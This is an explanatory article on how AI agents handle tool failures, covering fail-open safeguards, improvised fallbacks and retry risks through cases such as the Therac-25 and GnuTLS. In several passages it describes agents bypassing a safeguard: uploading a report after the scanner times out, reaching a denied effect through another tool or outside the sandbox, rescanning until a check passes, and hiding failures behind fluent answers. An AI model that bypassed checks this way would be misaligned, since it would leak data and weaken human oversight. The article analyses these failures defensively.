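# Unsafe fallback and retry behavior in AI agents

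## How an agent meets a failure and what can happen next

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools might read files, run commands, query a database or send email, and any of them can fail. A service might time out, a file might be missing, or a reply might arrive in a form that the surrounding program can't read. Ordinary software can fail in the same ways, and programmers have long written retries and substitutes to handle these failures. In an agent, the model can also come up with a substitute that no programmer planned, in the middle of a task.

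This is usually welcome, because an agent that gave up at the first timeout would be of little use. But a substitute can reach the goal without a protection that the normal route included. A safeguard is any check or limit meant to prevent harm, such as a content filter, a permission rule, a backup, an approval step, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach). Most safeguards are software, so they also time out and crash, and an agent may then have to decide what to do about a broken safeguard partway through its task.

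### The agent loop

The model by itself only produces text. The program that runs the agent, executes its tool calls and returns the results to it is the host. Developers often say "harness" instead, and *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines that word as everything in an agent apart from the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives much the same account of OpenAI's coding agent. In outline:

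1. The host sends the model the task, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with plain text, with a request to call a tool, or with both. The request is structured text that gives the tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
3. The host parses the request and checks it. Permission rules may allow the call, block it or hold it until a person approves. Developers can also add code of their own that runs just before the tool and can stop it.
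4. If the call passes, the tool runs.
5. The host appends the result to the conversation and goes back to the first step.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and the user reads that last reply. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on the number of rounds or on spending unless the developer adds one, so an agent that keeps meeting failures can keep trying for a long time.

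The model learns the result of a tool call only from the text returned in the fifth step. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *From Denial to Detour* that a success, a broken tool and a blocked call all return as the same kind of message, so the model can distinguish them only by the wording. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The *Errors* page in its documentation treats a tool error as an ordinary result with an error flag, and advises developers to include a recovery hint in the message because the model has no other information to work from. A second class of errors goes only to the host, and the model never sees them. A revision to the protocol's specification assigns failures of outside services, invalid inputs and business-logic errors all to the channel that the model reads.

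### Where the loop can break

When the model service is down or overloaded, the host may wait and try again, or it may pass the conversation to a different model, which may handle risky requests differently.

The parser can receive text it cannot interpret. A strict host rejects the text and prompts the model again. Anthropic's toolkit does this when a developer has specified an output format, and ends the run with an error if the attempts run out. A more lenient host infers the likely intended output, and may accept text that a strict parser would have rejected.

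The safeguard can fail too. A permission service might not respond, or a filter might crash on an unusual file. The host then either fails open, letting the action through unchecked, or fails closed, blocking the action. It will do one or the other even if nobody deliberately chose which.

Besides failing in familiar ways, tools can fail ambiguously. For example, an upload that times out may or may not have gone through. The agent's report to the user can also hide a failure. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent error" for a run that looks normal and ends in a fluent answer, although the result is wrong and no exception or warning alerted anyone. The evidence may be in a tool log that the user never opens.

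An agent can also lose a safety rule when nothing has failed. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the host replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step, which could include a safety rule stated only in the user's first message.

### Fault, denial and refusal

Three quite different events can stop an agent, and much depends on keeping them apart.

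A fault is a technical failure, such as a timeout or a missing file. It does not indicate whether the rules permit the action. A denial is the host's decision that the rules do not permit the action. A refusal is the model's decision not to do what the user asked. Anthropic's toolkit has a separate code for refusals, so developers can detect them directly.

An agent should respond to faults and denials in nearly opposite ways. Lian and colleagues explain the difference using effects and paths. An effect is a change that the policy governs, such as a customer file landing in a folder that outsiders can read, and a path is any tool call that produces it. Moving the file, copying it and rewriting it from scratch are three paths to the same effect. If the first path hits a fault, the agent should try another, because the effect is allowed, but if the agent is denied, it should give up the effect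 and tell the user.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, contains an older version of the same idea. It tells programmers to distinguish permanent errors from those worth retrying, and not to retry the permanent ones. A conventional program can do this by checking an error code, but an agent often has to infer from a sentence whether an error is permanent. According to Anthropic's guide, a Claude model that receives a denial typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach might be acceptable, such as working from a file the model has permission to read, or it might produce the forbidden effect with another tool.

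### Coded and improvised fallbacks

A retry is another attempt at a failed action, with the same or different settings. A fallback is a substitute for a failed method. The Amazon Web Services essay *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes failover, where a program repeats the action against another copy of the same service, from fallback proper, where it uses a different mechanism to get the same result. This distinction is useful for safety because a second copy of a virus scanner checks for the same viruses as the first, while a different product may not.

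Either kind of recovery can leave a system in degraded mode, in which it keeps running with some component missing, slow or replaced. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from a patient-registration task: taking the patient's name verbally for the clinical handoff and holding the registration data locally for now. The paper counts a step as fallback only if the agent can carry it out and it still moves the task forward, so calling for a person does not qualify. In the wider sense, fallback includes handing over to a person, because that also replaces the method that failed.

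Degraded mode can be safe, but it becomes dangerous when it involves a downgrade, which is a fallback to a method with weaker protection than the original. A downgrade can lead to protection loss, in which the agent performs a sensitive action without the safeguard its workflow required.

Fallbacks also differ in who writes them and when. A programmer writes a coded fallback in advance. It may be a single conditional that reads from the cache if the cache is healthy and otherwise queries the database. A reviewer can find that line and ask what the database branch omits, and a tester can force the program to take that branch.

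An improvised fallback is one that the agent chooses as it runs. Chen and colleagues explain that traditional software's control flow is fixed beforehand, while an agent's is determined at run time by the exchange between model and host. For example, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, when a Claude model sends a tool call with a missing parameter and gets an error back, it corrects the call and tries again two or three times before apologizing to the user. The developer's program doesn't need a retry loop for this to happen. The behavior comes from the model, and the developer learns about it from documentation or by watching the agent run.

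Developers cannot review an improvised fallback in the code beforehand, because it does not exist until a failure occurs. A model's output can also vary even with an identical prompt, so the same failure may produce a different fallback next time. Developers can still check in advance which tools the agent has, what each tool can access, and which safeguards cover it. The coverage is often uneven. Bolin explains that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent that switches from the shell to one of those tools after an error is therefore under different safeguards, perhaps without any sign of this in the conversation.

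Some cases fall between the two kinds. For example, a programmer may recommend another tool in an error message. The advice is fixed in advance, but the model determines whether and when the agent follows it.

### A report, a scanner and an upload

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that the rest of this discussion will use. A user asks an agent to upload a report to an external service. The agent is supposed to scan the report for sensitive information, confirm that the upload is authorized, and then upload it, but the scanner times out.

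This is a fault. No one has forbidden the upload or determined whether the report is clean. The agent can respond in several ways.

| What the agent does next | What happens to the protection | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same scan again | Kept, provided that the agent waits for a real result | Finishes late, if the scanner recovers |
| Runs a lighter scan, for instance of the first page only | Weakened: a downgrade | Finishes |
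| Uses another scanner | Kept, if that scanner looks for the same kinds of data in the whole file | Finishes |
| Uploads the report unscanned | Lost | Finishes |
| Stops and asks the user | Kept | Waits for an answer |

The first and third options show why a ban on all recovery would be too crude. Ma and colleagues distinguish recovery that restores a workflow's function from recovery that also preserves its security, and they note that a safe replacement can use a different sequence of tools. It must establish the same conditions before the sensitive step. The scanner was a way to establish one of those conditions. When it fails, the requirement that someone check the report before it leaves the organization still applies in full, but it has not been met.

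A scanner timeout does not undo the agent's progress on the other conditions. If the agent had already confirmed authorization, that confirmation may still hold, and there is no need to restart the whole workflow. But evidence about a file applies only to the version that was checked. If the second scanner passes the report and the agent then corrects a table in it, the corrected version needs a new scan.

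The order of operations also matters. A scan after the upload may reveal that sensitive data has leaked, but it cannot prevent the leak. Ma and colleagues make the same point about backups. An agent that copies a file before editing it keeps the original, while an agent that edits first ends up with two copies of the edited version. Both runs contain the same two operations and leave a backup file, so someone who checked only that a backup exists would pass both.

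### Why these paths stay hidden

The simplest reason fallbacks fail is that they seldom run. The scanner in the example might work for months before its first timeout. Google warns that code that doesn't run in normal operation is often broken, and that the staff operating a service have little experience with its emergency mode when it starts. AWS similarly warns that bugs can go unnoticed in a fallback for years, and by the time they appear, the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

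Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began to show shipping speeds next to products, using data from a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the site's traffic. Engineers put a cache in front of the database and had the web servers query the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The entire website went down, and fulfillment centers around the world stopped too because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have left customers without shipping speeds for a while.

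In that incident, the cache had in effect been protecting the database, though it wasn't a filter or a permission check, and the fallback removed that protection at the worst moment. The AWS essay asks why anyone had bothered with the cache if direct queries were more reliable. A fallback is almost always worse than the first method in some way, or it would have been the first choice. People write fallbacks to keep a service available, so they naturally judge a substitute by whether it returns an answer. They can easily overlook whether it also performs a check that the first method performed incidentally. An agent told to get a report uploaded can overlook this too.

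Testing can miss these problems. Engineers can use fault injection, causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds, but AWS cautions that an artificial failure may not reproduce the conditions around a real one. For example, if a program cannot get memory, the whole machine is probably short of it, but a test that fakes one failed request leaves the rest of the machine healthy. Failures can also combine across several services, which multiplies the cases to test. When an agent improvises a fallback, one good run does not show what it will do on the next.

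The failure may not be visible in the result. Three of the five rows in the table end with the report uploaded, and a fourth does if the scanner recovers. In those cases, the user sees the upload they asked for. A benchmark that scores only task completion gives full marks to the agent that skipped the scan and a lower score to the one that stopped to ask.

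## Safeguards that let actions through when they break

When the scanner in the upload example times out, the host's programmers may already have decided what happens to the report, perhaps without realizing it. The usual rule for such cases is fail-safe defaults, one of eight principles for protecting information on shared computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this rule, a system denies access by default and grants it only when stated conditions hold.

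"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that a programming mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains. A mistake in a mechanism that picks out what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Many safeguards around agents are of the second kind. A scanner for sensitive data, for example, passes everything it doesn't flag. If it crashes and the host looks only for flags, the host finds none and the upload goes ahead. The host can avoid this by requiring a positive "clean" result before it uploads anything.

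MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of software weaknesses, lists designs that break the principle under *CWE-636*, also known as "failing open". The entry covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. MITRE says the usual cause is a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and support costs down. For example, a network switch normally sends each message only to the recipient's line. When its address table overflows, it may send every message to every line, where an eavesdropper can read it. The network still works, so administrators have little reason to check for a problem.

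MITRE observed in 2008 that few such design flaws become public because they are hard to fix. The page *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* in GCVE's public vulnerability database lists 129 vulnerabilities of this type. One entry is an advisory about the AI agent OpenClaw, since withdrawn as a duplicate. OpenClaw's code for the chat service Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing.

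### Browsers that got no answer

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. If someone steals the website's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority each time they connected, but sometimes no answer came. ImperialViolet (2014), the blog of the Google engineer Adam Langley, uses "hard-fail" for rejecting the certificate in that case, which is failing closed, and "soft-fail" for accepting it, which is failing open.

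Browsers used soft-fail, which means they accepted a certificate if the authority that issued it didn't answer a query about whether it had been revoked. Langley gave two reasons for this in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). The login page of a public wireless network often uses a secure connection while the network blocks all other traffic, including the query. A browser that required an answer could not open the login page, so its user could not get online. And if an authority's servers went down, such a browser could not open any website with a certificate from that authority.

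But the check exists mainly to protect users when an attacker is impersonating a website, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the query too. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It might work 99% of the time, but it fails in the 1% when it is needed. Successful checks also made users wait about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and they showed the authority which sites each user was visiting.

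Langley's team planned to turn off the online checks and have Chrome download a list of revoked certificates through its ordinary update mechanism. The browser would then check certificates against its own copy of the list, without needing an answer from a server while connecting. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to keep blocking them from the time of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. The list had to stay small, so it would leave out the many revocations that certificate authorities make for administrative reasons.

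Browsers kept soft-fail despite the criticism. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug exposed the secret keys of many websites, and their owners had to replace and revoke certificates in bulk. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, on why browsers remained vulnerable afterward, reported that all major browsers still accepted a certificate by default when the revocation check got no answer.

### An error code that counted as success

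The browser makers chose this behavior deliberately, but in GnuTLS, a free library that programs use to make encrypted connections, it came from a bug. *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls* (Hoger, 2014) describes how the library reported success when certain errors interrupted certificate verification. A program could therefore accept a certificate that no trusted authority had issued.

The cause was a mix-up between two ways of reporting a result. Melissa Elliott, a researcher at the security company Veracode, told Threatpost that the function should have returned true or false, but the faulty code returned specific error codes, some of them negative. GnuTLS is written in C, where any number except zero counts as true, so when the check broke down and returned an error code, the rest of the program treated the result as "valid".

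Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos of Red Hat noticed problems while adding features to the validation code, then began a full audit. Red Hat opened its record of the bug on February 25, 2014 and shipped the first fixes on March 3. The bug was by then more than 13 years old and affected every version of GnuTLS since the project began in late 2000, according to *A Longstanding GnuTLS Certificate Validation Botch*, a summary on Linux.com. Genuine certificates had always passed, so the bug was hard to notice in ordinary use, which is consistent with the 1975 argument.

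A check has at least three outcomes: the item passed, the item failed, or the check didn't finish. Code that stores the result as yes or no has to count an unfinished check as a pass or a fail, and a programmer can easily make that choice without thinking about it.

### Defaults in agent safeguards

Developers often add checks to an agent with a guardrail library, which is code that wraps calls to the model and inspects the content. The security company Mend publishes one. As of May 2026, Mend's *Error handling* gave the default as `raise_guardrail_errors=False`, so a crashed check does not stop the request. The library returns a result in which `execution_failed` is true and `enforcement_triggered` is false, because Mend doesn't count an execution error as a safety violation. Code that reads only `enforcement_triggered` will treat a crashed check as one that passed, the same mistake as in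 GnuTLS. With `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the library passes the error on to the developer's program, which can then block the request.

Mend calls the permissive mode "fail-safe" and the strict one "fail-secure". In the 1975 sense, "fail-safe" would describe the strict mode, so a developer who chose by name could easily pick the wrong one.

Some of the errors Mend lists are also permanent. A timeout is usually temporary, but an invalid model name or a missing software component could make the check fail on every request. With the default setting, the application would carry on normally and the check would never run.

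A plugin from the developer cdot65 that connects agents to Prisma AIRS, a commercial scanning service, has the opposite default. As of March 2026, cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* gave it as `fail_closed: true`. If a scan fails, the plugin blocks the tool call and reports that the security scan failed. It also keeps an unscanned user message out of the conversation history and replaces an unscanned reply with an apology. Setting `fail_closed: false` lets all three through. Some parts of the plugin don't have this setting, including two that only write audit logs and one that redacts text by matching patterns without using an outside service.

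The plugin refuses to start if the fail-closed setting is combined with what cdot65 calls probabilistic mode, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. If the model doesn't request one during an outage, no scan fails, so the fail-closed rule is never triggered. More generally, any fail-closed setting works only if the host attempts the check every time. It doesn't stop an agent from skipping a failed check itself, or protect an input route that nobody screens.

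When a content filter hosted by another company doesn't reply, the developer's error handling determines what happens next. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a commentary by one engineer, describes how developers make this choice by accident. Code that catches the timeout, logs it and continues has failed open, while code that turns any unexpected response from the filter into a refusal has failed closed. The author thinks almost no team could say which its own system does. Changing the behavior may mean rewriting the error handler, because there may be no named setting for it.

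Sandboxes for coding agents usually depend on features of the operating system and can't start on a machine without them. The host then has to either stop or run the agent's commands with the user's full access to files and networks. MITRE has a narrower entry beneath CWE-636 for programs that keep running after a failed start, "Non-exit on Failed Initialization". Running without a sandbox is worse than a filter timeout in one way, because it lasts for the whole session. It's also hard to notice, since most commands produce the same output inside a sandbox and outside it. A warning at startup helps only if someone reads it, and agents often run unattended on servers.

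### When 0.1% is the wrong figure

Suppose that a check is unavailable 0.1% of the time and that the host fails open. Out of a million actions, about 1,000 go through unscreened:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Most of those actions would be harmless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the million actions include 100 harmful ones, and the expected number that coincide with an outage is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. A developer who saw those figures might reasonably decide to fail open.

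That last step assumes that outages and harmful actions are independent. The developer needs the probability that the check is down when a harmful action arrives. An attacker who can cause the outage might raise that probability from 0.001 to nearly 1, and the expected number of harmful actions that get through from 0.1 to nearly 100. The check could still have 99.9% availability for the month, because the attacker needs it to be down only briefly.

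Heavy load distorts the first figure too. An outage rate of 0.1% comes to about 43 minutes a month. If those minutes fall when traffic is ten times its average, the host lets through about 10,000 unscreened actions in every million. The tianpan.co commentary predicts that outages will fall at such times, because teams tend to give their guard models only a fraction of the main model's capacity. It gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and a team could check it by comparing its filter's timeouts with its traffic.

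The 1,000 unscreened actions also cluster during outages. In a single outage, an agent might read a confidential file, copy the contents into a message and send it, without a working check at any step. If the unscreened actions were scattered at random, an agent that got one harmful step past the filter would probably have its next step checked.

### The case for failing open

Failing closed can make an agent abandon many tasks. If a task has 100 screened actions and each check independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A host that ends the task at the first failed check would therefore abandon nearly one in ten such tasks. Retries would let many of them continue, but not during a long outage.

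Checks that block requests when they break can cause large outages at cloud companies. Google's Service Control checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorized and within quota. In May 2025, Google added new quota checks without proper error handling. The faulty code didn't run during the gradual rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. On June 12, such a change, with blank fields, spread worldwide within seconds and sent Service Control into a crash loop in every region. Some regions started to recover within 40 minutes, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. In its report, which a customer republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google promised to isolate the checks and make them fail open, so that Service Control can still serve requests when one of them breaks.

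Failing open seems clearly right for quota checks. If the check disappears for an hour, some customers use more than their share. It is riskier for authorization checks, because strangers might read a customer's data. Google did not specify in the report whether the new design would let authorization checks fail open as well.

Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first to a change in database permissions, which left the company's bot detector with a configuration file it could not handle. The detector crashed, and because the network dropped traffic by default when that happened, Cloudflare's customers were largely offline for about two hours and ten minutes. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan, concludes that the network should have let the traffic through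 with a passable bot classification.

The second outage, on December 5, affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explained that engineers were rushing out protection against a newly announced vulnerability and switched off an internal testing tool that got in the way, which exposed a years-old bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that rushing out a security fix trades reliability for security, as failing closed does. Cloudflare's remedies included what it called "fail-open" error handling. If a configuration file is corrupt, the software should log the error, then return to a known good state or pass the traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare also said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed.

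By May 2026, Cloudflare had reported that its systems now use the last good configuration where they can, which it calls "fail stale", and that where they can't, engineers decided case by case whether to fail open or closed. Chrome's downloaded list of revoked certificates works in a similar way. If an agent's permission service doesn't respond, an hour-old copy of the permission rules may be a decent substitute, unless someone has withdrawn a permission in that hour.

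The outages showed another drawback of failing closed. Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair, and some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. For staff access, the company built backup authorization routes for 18 important services, and in April 2026 it ran a drill with more than 200 people. Adding a second way to run a check is often a better use of effort than debating whether it should fail open or closed.

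### Choosing by the action

These companies were mostly weighing a small, temporary loss of filtering against a very large loss of service. In the upload example, letting the action through is the greater risk, because a leaked report can't be recalled, while a late one is only a nuisance. This suggests a compromise in which the host fails open for minor or reversible actions and closed for severe or irreversible ones. The tianpan.co commentary recommends a similar approach, which sorts actions by comparing the harm from a missed block with the harm from a false outage.

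The comparison can be put as an inequality. Let *q* be the probability that an action during the outage is one the check would have stopped, *H* the harm if it goes through, and *D* the cost of blocking or delaying a legitimate action. When *q* is small, failing open is worthwhile roughly when

*q* × *H* < *D*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a leak costs $1 million, one report in 10,000 contains something the scanner would catch, and a delay costs $20. Each unscanned upload has an expected cost of $100, so the host should wait. A web search that could do at most $100 of harm has an expected cost of at most one cent, so it should go ahead.

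The weak point in this calculation is *q*, because an outage is evidence about its value. If an attacker caused the outage, *q* might be near 1, and then even the search should stop. The host usually can't determine why a check timed out. It therefore makes sense to fail closed for severe actions, whatever the usual rate of harm, and to use the calculation only when the worst outcome is tolerable.

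Reversibility is also hard to judge. Reading a file changes nothing, but it puts the contents in the conversation, where a later step can send them out. An edit is reversible if a backup exists, but the backup may have failed in the same outage. A shell tool can list a folder or delete it, so a rule for the whole tool will be too strict or too lax. One part of cdot65's plugin still blocks whole tools after a failed scan, using a fixed list of sensitive tools plus the tools that write and edit files. This is crude, but it needs no judgment from a model and no outside service during the outage. The argument for choosing by reversibility seems sound within these limits, though it rests on reasoning and cases like these rather than a trial comparing that approach with a single default.

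Failing closed can also let an attacker stop the service. The tianpan.co commentary cites research in which planted text made a widely used safety model wrongly block over 97% of the requests that contained it. Most organizations would presumably still prefer this disruption to a leak or a deletion.

The same commentary suggests that when a filter fails, the host could fall back to a simpler check, such as pattern matching or a smaller model on the same machine, and alert someone to every bypass. That may be enough for a brainstorming chat. In the report, though, a pattern matcher might find a credit card number but miss a paragraph about a pending merger, and the host would then record a passed check after running a weaker scan.

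## Retries, and retries with something weaker

The simplest response to a scanner timeout is to run the same scan again. A scan only reads the file, so the main downside of repeating it is the delay. Repeating an upload or a payment is riskier, because the first attempt may have worked before the error appeared.

### The proceed key on the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits and government records. When the software detected a problem, it either suspended the treatment, so that the operator had to reset the machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" and resume with the same settings, up to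 five times.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused five seconds into a treatment with the message "H-tilt" and a display that read "no dose". Each time the operator pressed the key to proceed, the machine paused again, and after the fifth pause it suspended the treatment. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

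In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst of radiation hit him. The operator was outside the shielded room and could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

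The second accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 shows most clearly how much a retry can add. The patient should have received 86 rads in total. AECL's preliminary measurements put each faulty burst at 4,000 to 5,000 rads, and the operator pressed the proceed key once, which doubled the dose.

Programming errors caused the Tyler overdoses and the second one at Yakima, and the retries repeated the overdoses. The operators had some reason to press the key, because the machine stopped often and almost always harmlessly. Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all of which looked like underdoses. Because these messages usually indicated an underdose, they were a poor warning of a massive overdose.

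After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A retry cap can stop endless loops, but it doesn't help when a single retry is harmful. It could not have prevented the second bursts at Tyler and Yakima, where the operators pressed the key only once. AECL agreed to the stricter rule in December 1986, under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, but had not yet installed the changes at Yakima when the accident happened there a month later.

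### Timeouts that hide a completed action

Suppose the agent has scanned the report and sent the upload, but gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the service may have stored the report and only the reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) warn in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout alone does not show that an action with side effects failed. If the agent uploads again, there may be two copies outside the organization, and someone who later deletes one may not know about the other. If the action is a payment, retrying it may charge the customer twice.

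An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging a card isn't. Programmers can use an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to the request, to make a charge safe to retry. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. The client must reuse the key when it retries and create a new one for each new purchase. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different charge details.

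*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat actions by mistake. In 25,930 runs, nine recent models did office tasks, such as billing customers or announcing a software release, using six simulated services that were deliberately made to fail. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted even if the agent later refunded it.

When the service had done the work and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked first whether the action had gone through, for example by listing recent charges. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

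Checking before retrying did not prevent duplicates when the original request was still pending. In this condition, the service carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent timed out, checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and both went through. Even the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. In another condition, the network delivered a single request twice and reported success. The duplication rate was 74% and barely differed between strong and weak models, since nothing in the conversation indicated a problem.

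Li proves that no amount of checking alone can solve the delayed case. A request that times out might be lost for good, or it might arrive in an hour. For that first hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty list in both cases. If the request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. But if it resends within the hour, it will also resend when the request is only delayed, because it cannot tell the two cases apart, and the delayed request will then create a duplicate.

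The agent can avoid this problem by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a host that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a host that waited up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Idempotency keys worked much better. Originally, only two of the eleven non-idempotent actions accepted them. After Li added support for keys to all eleven and described it in the tools' documentation, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. The table pools four models, one of which is weak.

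| What went wrong | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates when every tool accepts keys |
|---|---|---|
| The reply got lost after the action succeeded | 9% | 4% |
| The service reported an error after the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in transit at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

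The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry. In the delayed condition, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. A host could enforce reuse by assigning the key itself and keeping it fixed until the action is settled.

Hosts can also make this worse, because many client libraries retry failed requests automatically before the model learns of any failure. When Li added automatic retries, up to three per request, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. These hidden retries multiply with the agent's own, so an agent that makes three attempts can send up to twelve requests while its conversation shows only three.

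A more careful layer checked whether an action had taken effect before allowing a repeat, and the model was informed of this check. This helped the weakest model a good deal. But in the delayed cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the simulated human operator for help less often (3% instead of 12%) and duplicated actions more often (71% instead of 50%). It apparently relied on the check, which couldn't detect a request still in transit. Similarly, agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check (13%) than when they did (about 30%), because without one they usually asked the operator.

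The exact rates depend on Li's mix of tools and faults, and real services may fail differently. The rates may also be lower than in everyday use, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% even for faults that a simple check could resolve. The agents didn't seem to take more care with irreversible actions such as sending an email, although the difference was too small to be sure.

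### Bugs in the retry code

Experienced programmers also make many mistakes in retry code. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) studied 70 retry bugs in eight widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data. The causes split almost evenly between mistakes about whether to retry (36%), when and how often to retry (33%), and how to retry without leaving the system in a bad state (31%).

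In one of the bugs, Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets, retried after permission failures because its code classed them as input/output errors and retried all such errors. In another part of the system, programmers had correctly excluded permission failures from retries, but other code wrapped the failure in a more general error that the program always retried. An agent's host can also lose the distinction between permission failures and other errors if it reports every blocked call as "tool error".

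Elasticsearch, a search engine, treated a user's cancellation as a temporary fault and kept trying indefinitely to save the canceled job's results. Hive, a data warehouse, put canceled tasks back in the queue. The equivalent for an agent would be the host restarting a task after someone presses "stop".

A retry can also fail because of files left behind by the first attempt. When the database HBase emptied a table, it created a new set of files. If that step failed partway, the retry failed too because the first files were still there. An agent that resumes a half-finished file migration could hit the same problem, and might then delete whatever is in the way.

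Close to 10% of the existing tests ran code that could retry, but the errors that trigger a retry almost never occurred during a test. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of tests caused such errors on purpose, and most of those just confirmed that the program caught the error. Stoica and colleagues reused the existing tests with injected errors, searched the source code with GPT-4 and conventional analysis, and found 109 new retry bugs.

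### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each try has a probability *p* of a harmful result and that the tries are independent. One try is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful result is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, this gives 9.6% for five tries and 33% for twenty. The twelve hidden requests in the earlier example would give about 22%. A developer who measured a 2% risk in single attempts could badly underestimate the risk of a host that retries repeatedly.

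The formula also applies to repeated checks. A scanner might miss a certain leak at random in 2% of scans. If an agent rescans the report until it passes, for up to twenty scans in total, the leak has a 33% chance of getting through. The host can prevent this by treating the first "sensitive data found" result as final until someone changes the report.

In practice, tries are often not independent, partly because they can share a cause. On the Therac-25, the conditions that produced the first overdose were still there when the operator pressed "P". In a hypothetical example, 2% of tasks have a flaw that makes every try harmful, and the other 98% have none. Twenty tries per task then harm 2% of tasks, rather than the 33% they would harm if each try had an independent 2% chance of causing harm. But each flawed task is harmed twenty times, so the average is 0.4 harmful results per task in both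 cases.

Failures can also make later attempts more dangerous. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that retries mostly make things worse in large systems, because overload often triggers them and they add to the load. If a host fails open when its safety filter is overloaded, a burst of retries could overload the filter and let later attempts through unchecked.

Retries are more complicated with an agent because it sees a record of the last try before making the next. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment with very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. In their own tests, somewhat larger open models tended to do the opposite. After a temporary error, five of six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time, although repeating it was the right response. The number of tries therefore depends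 on the model and on how the host presents the error.

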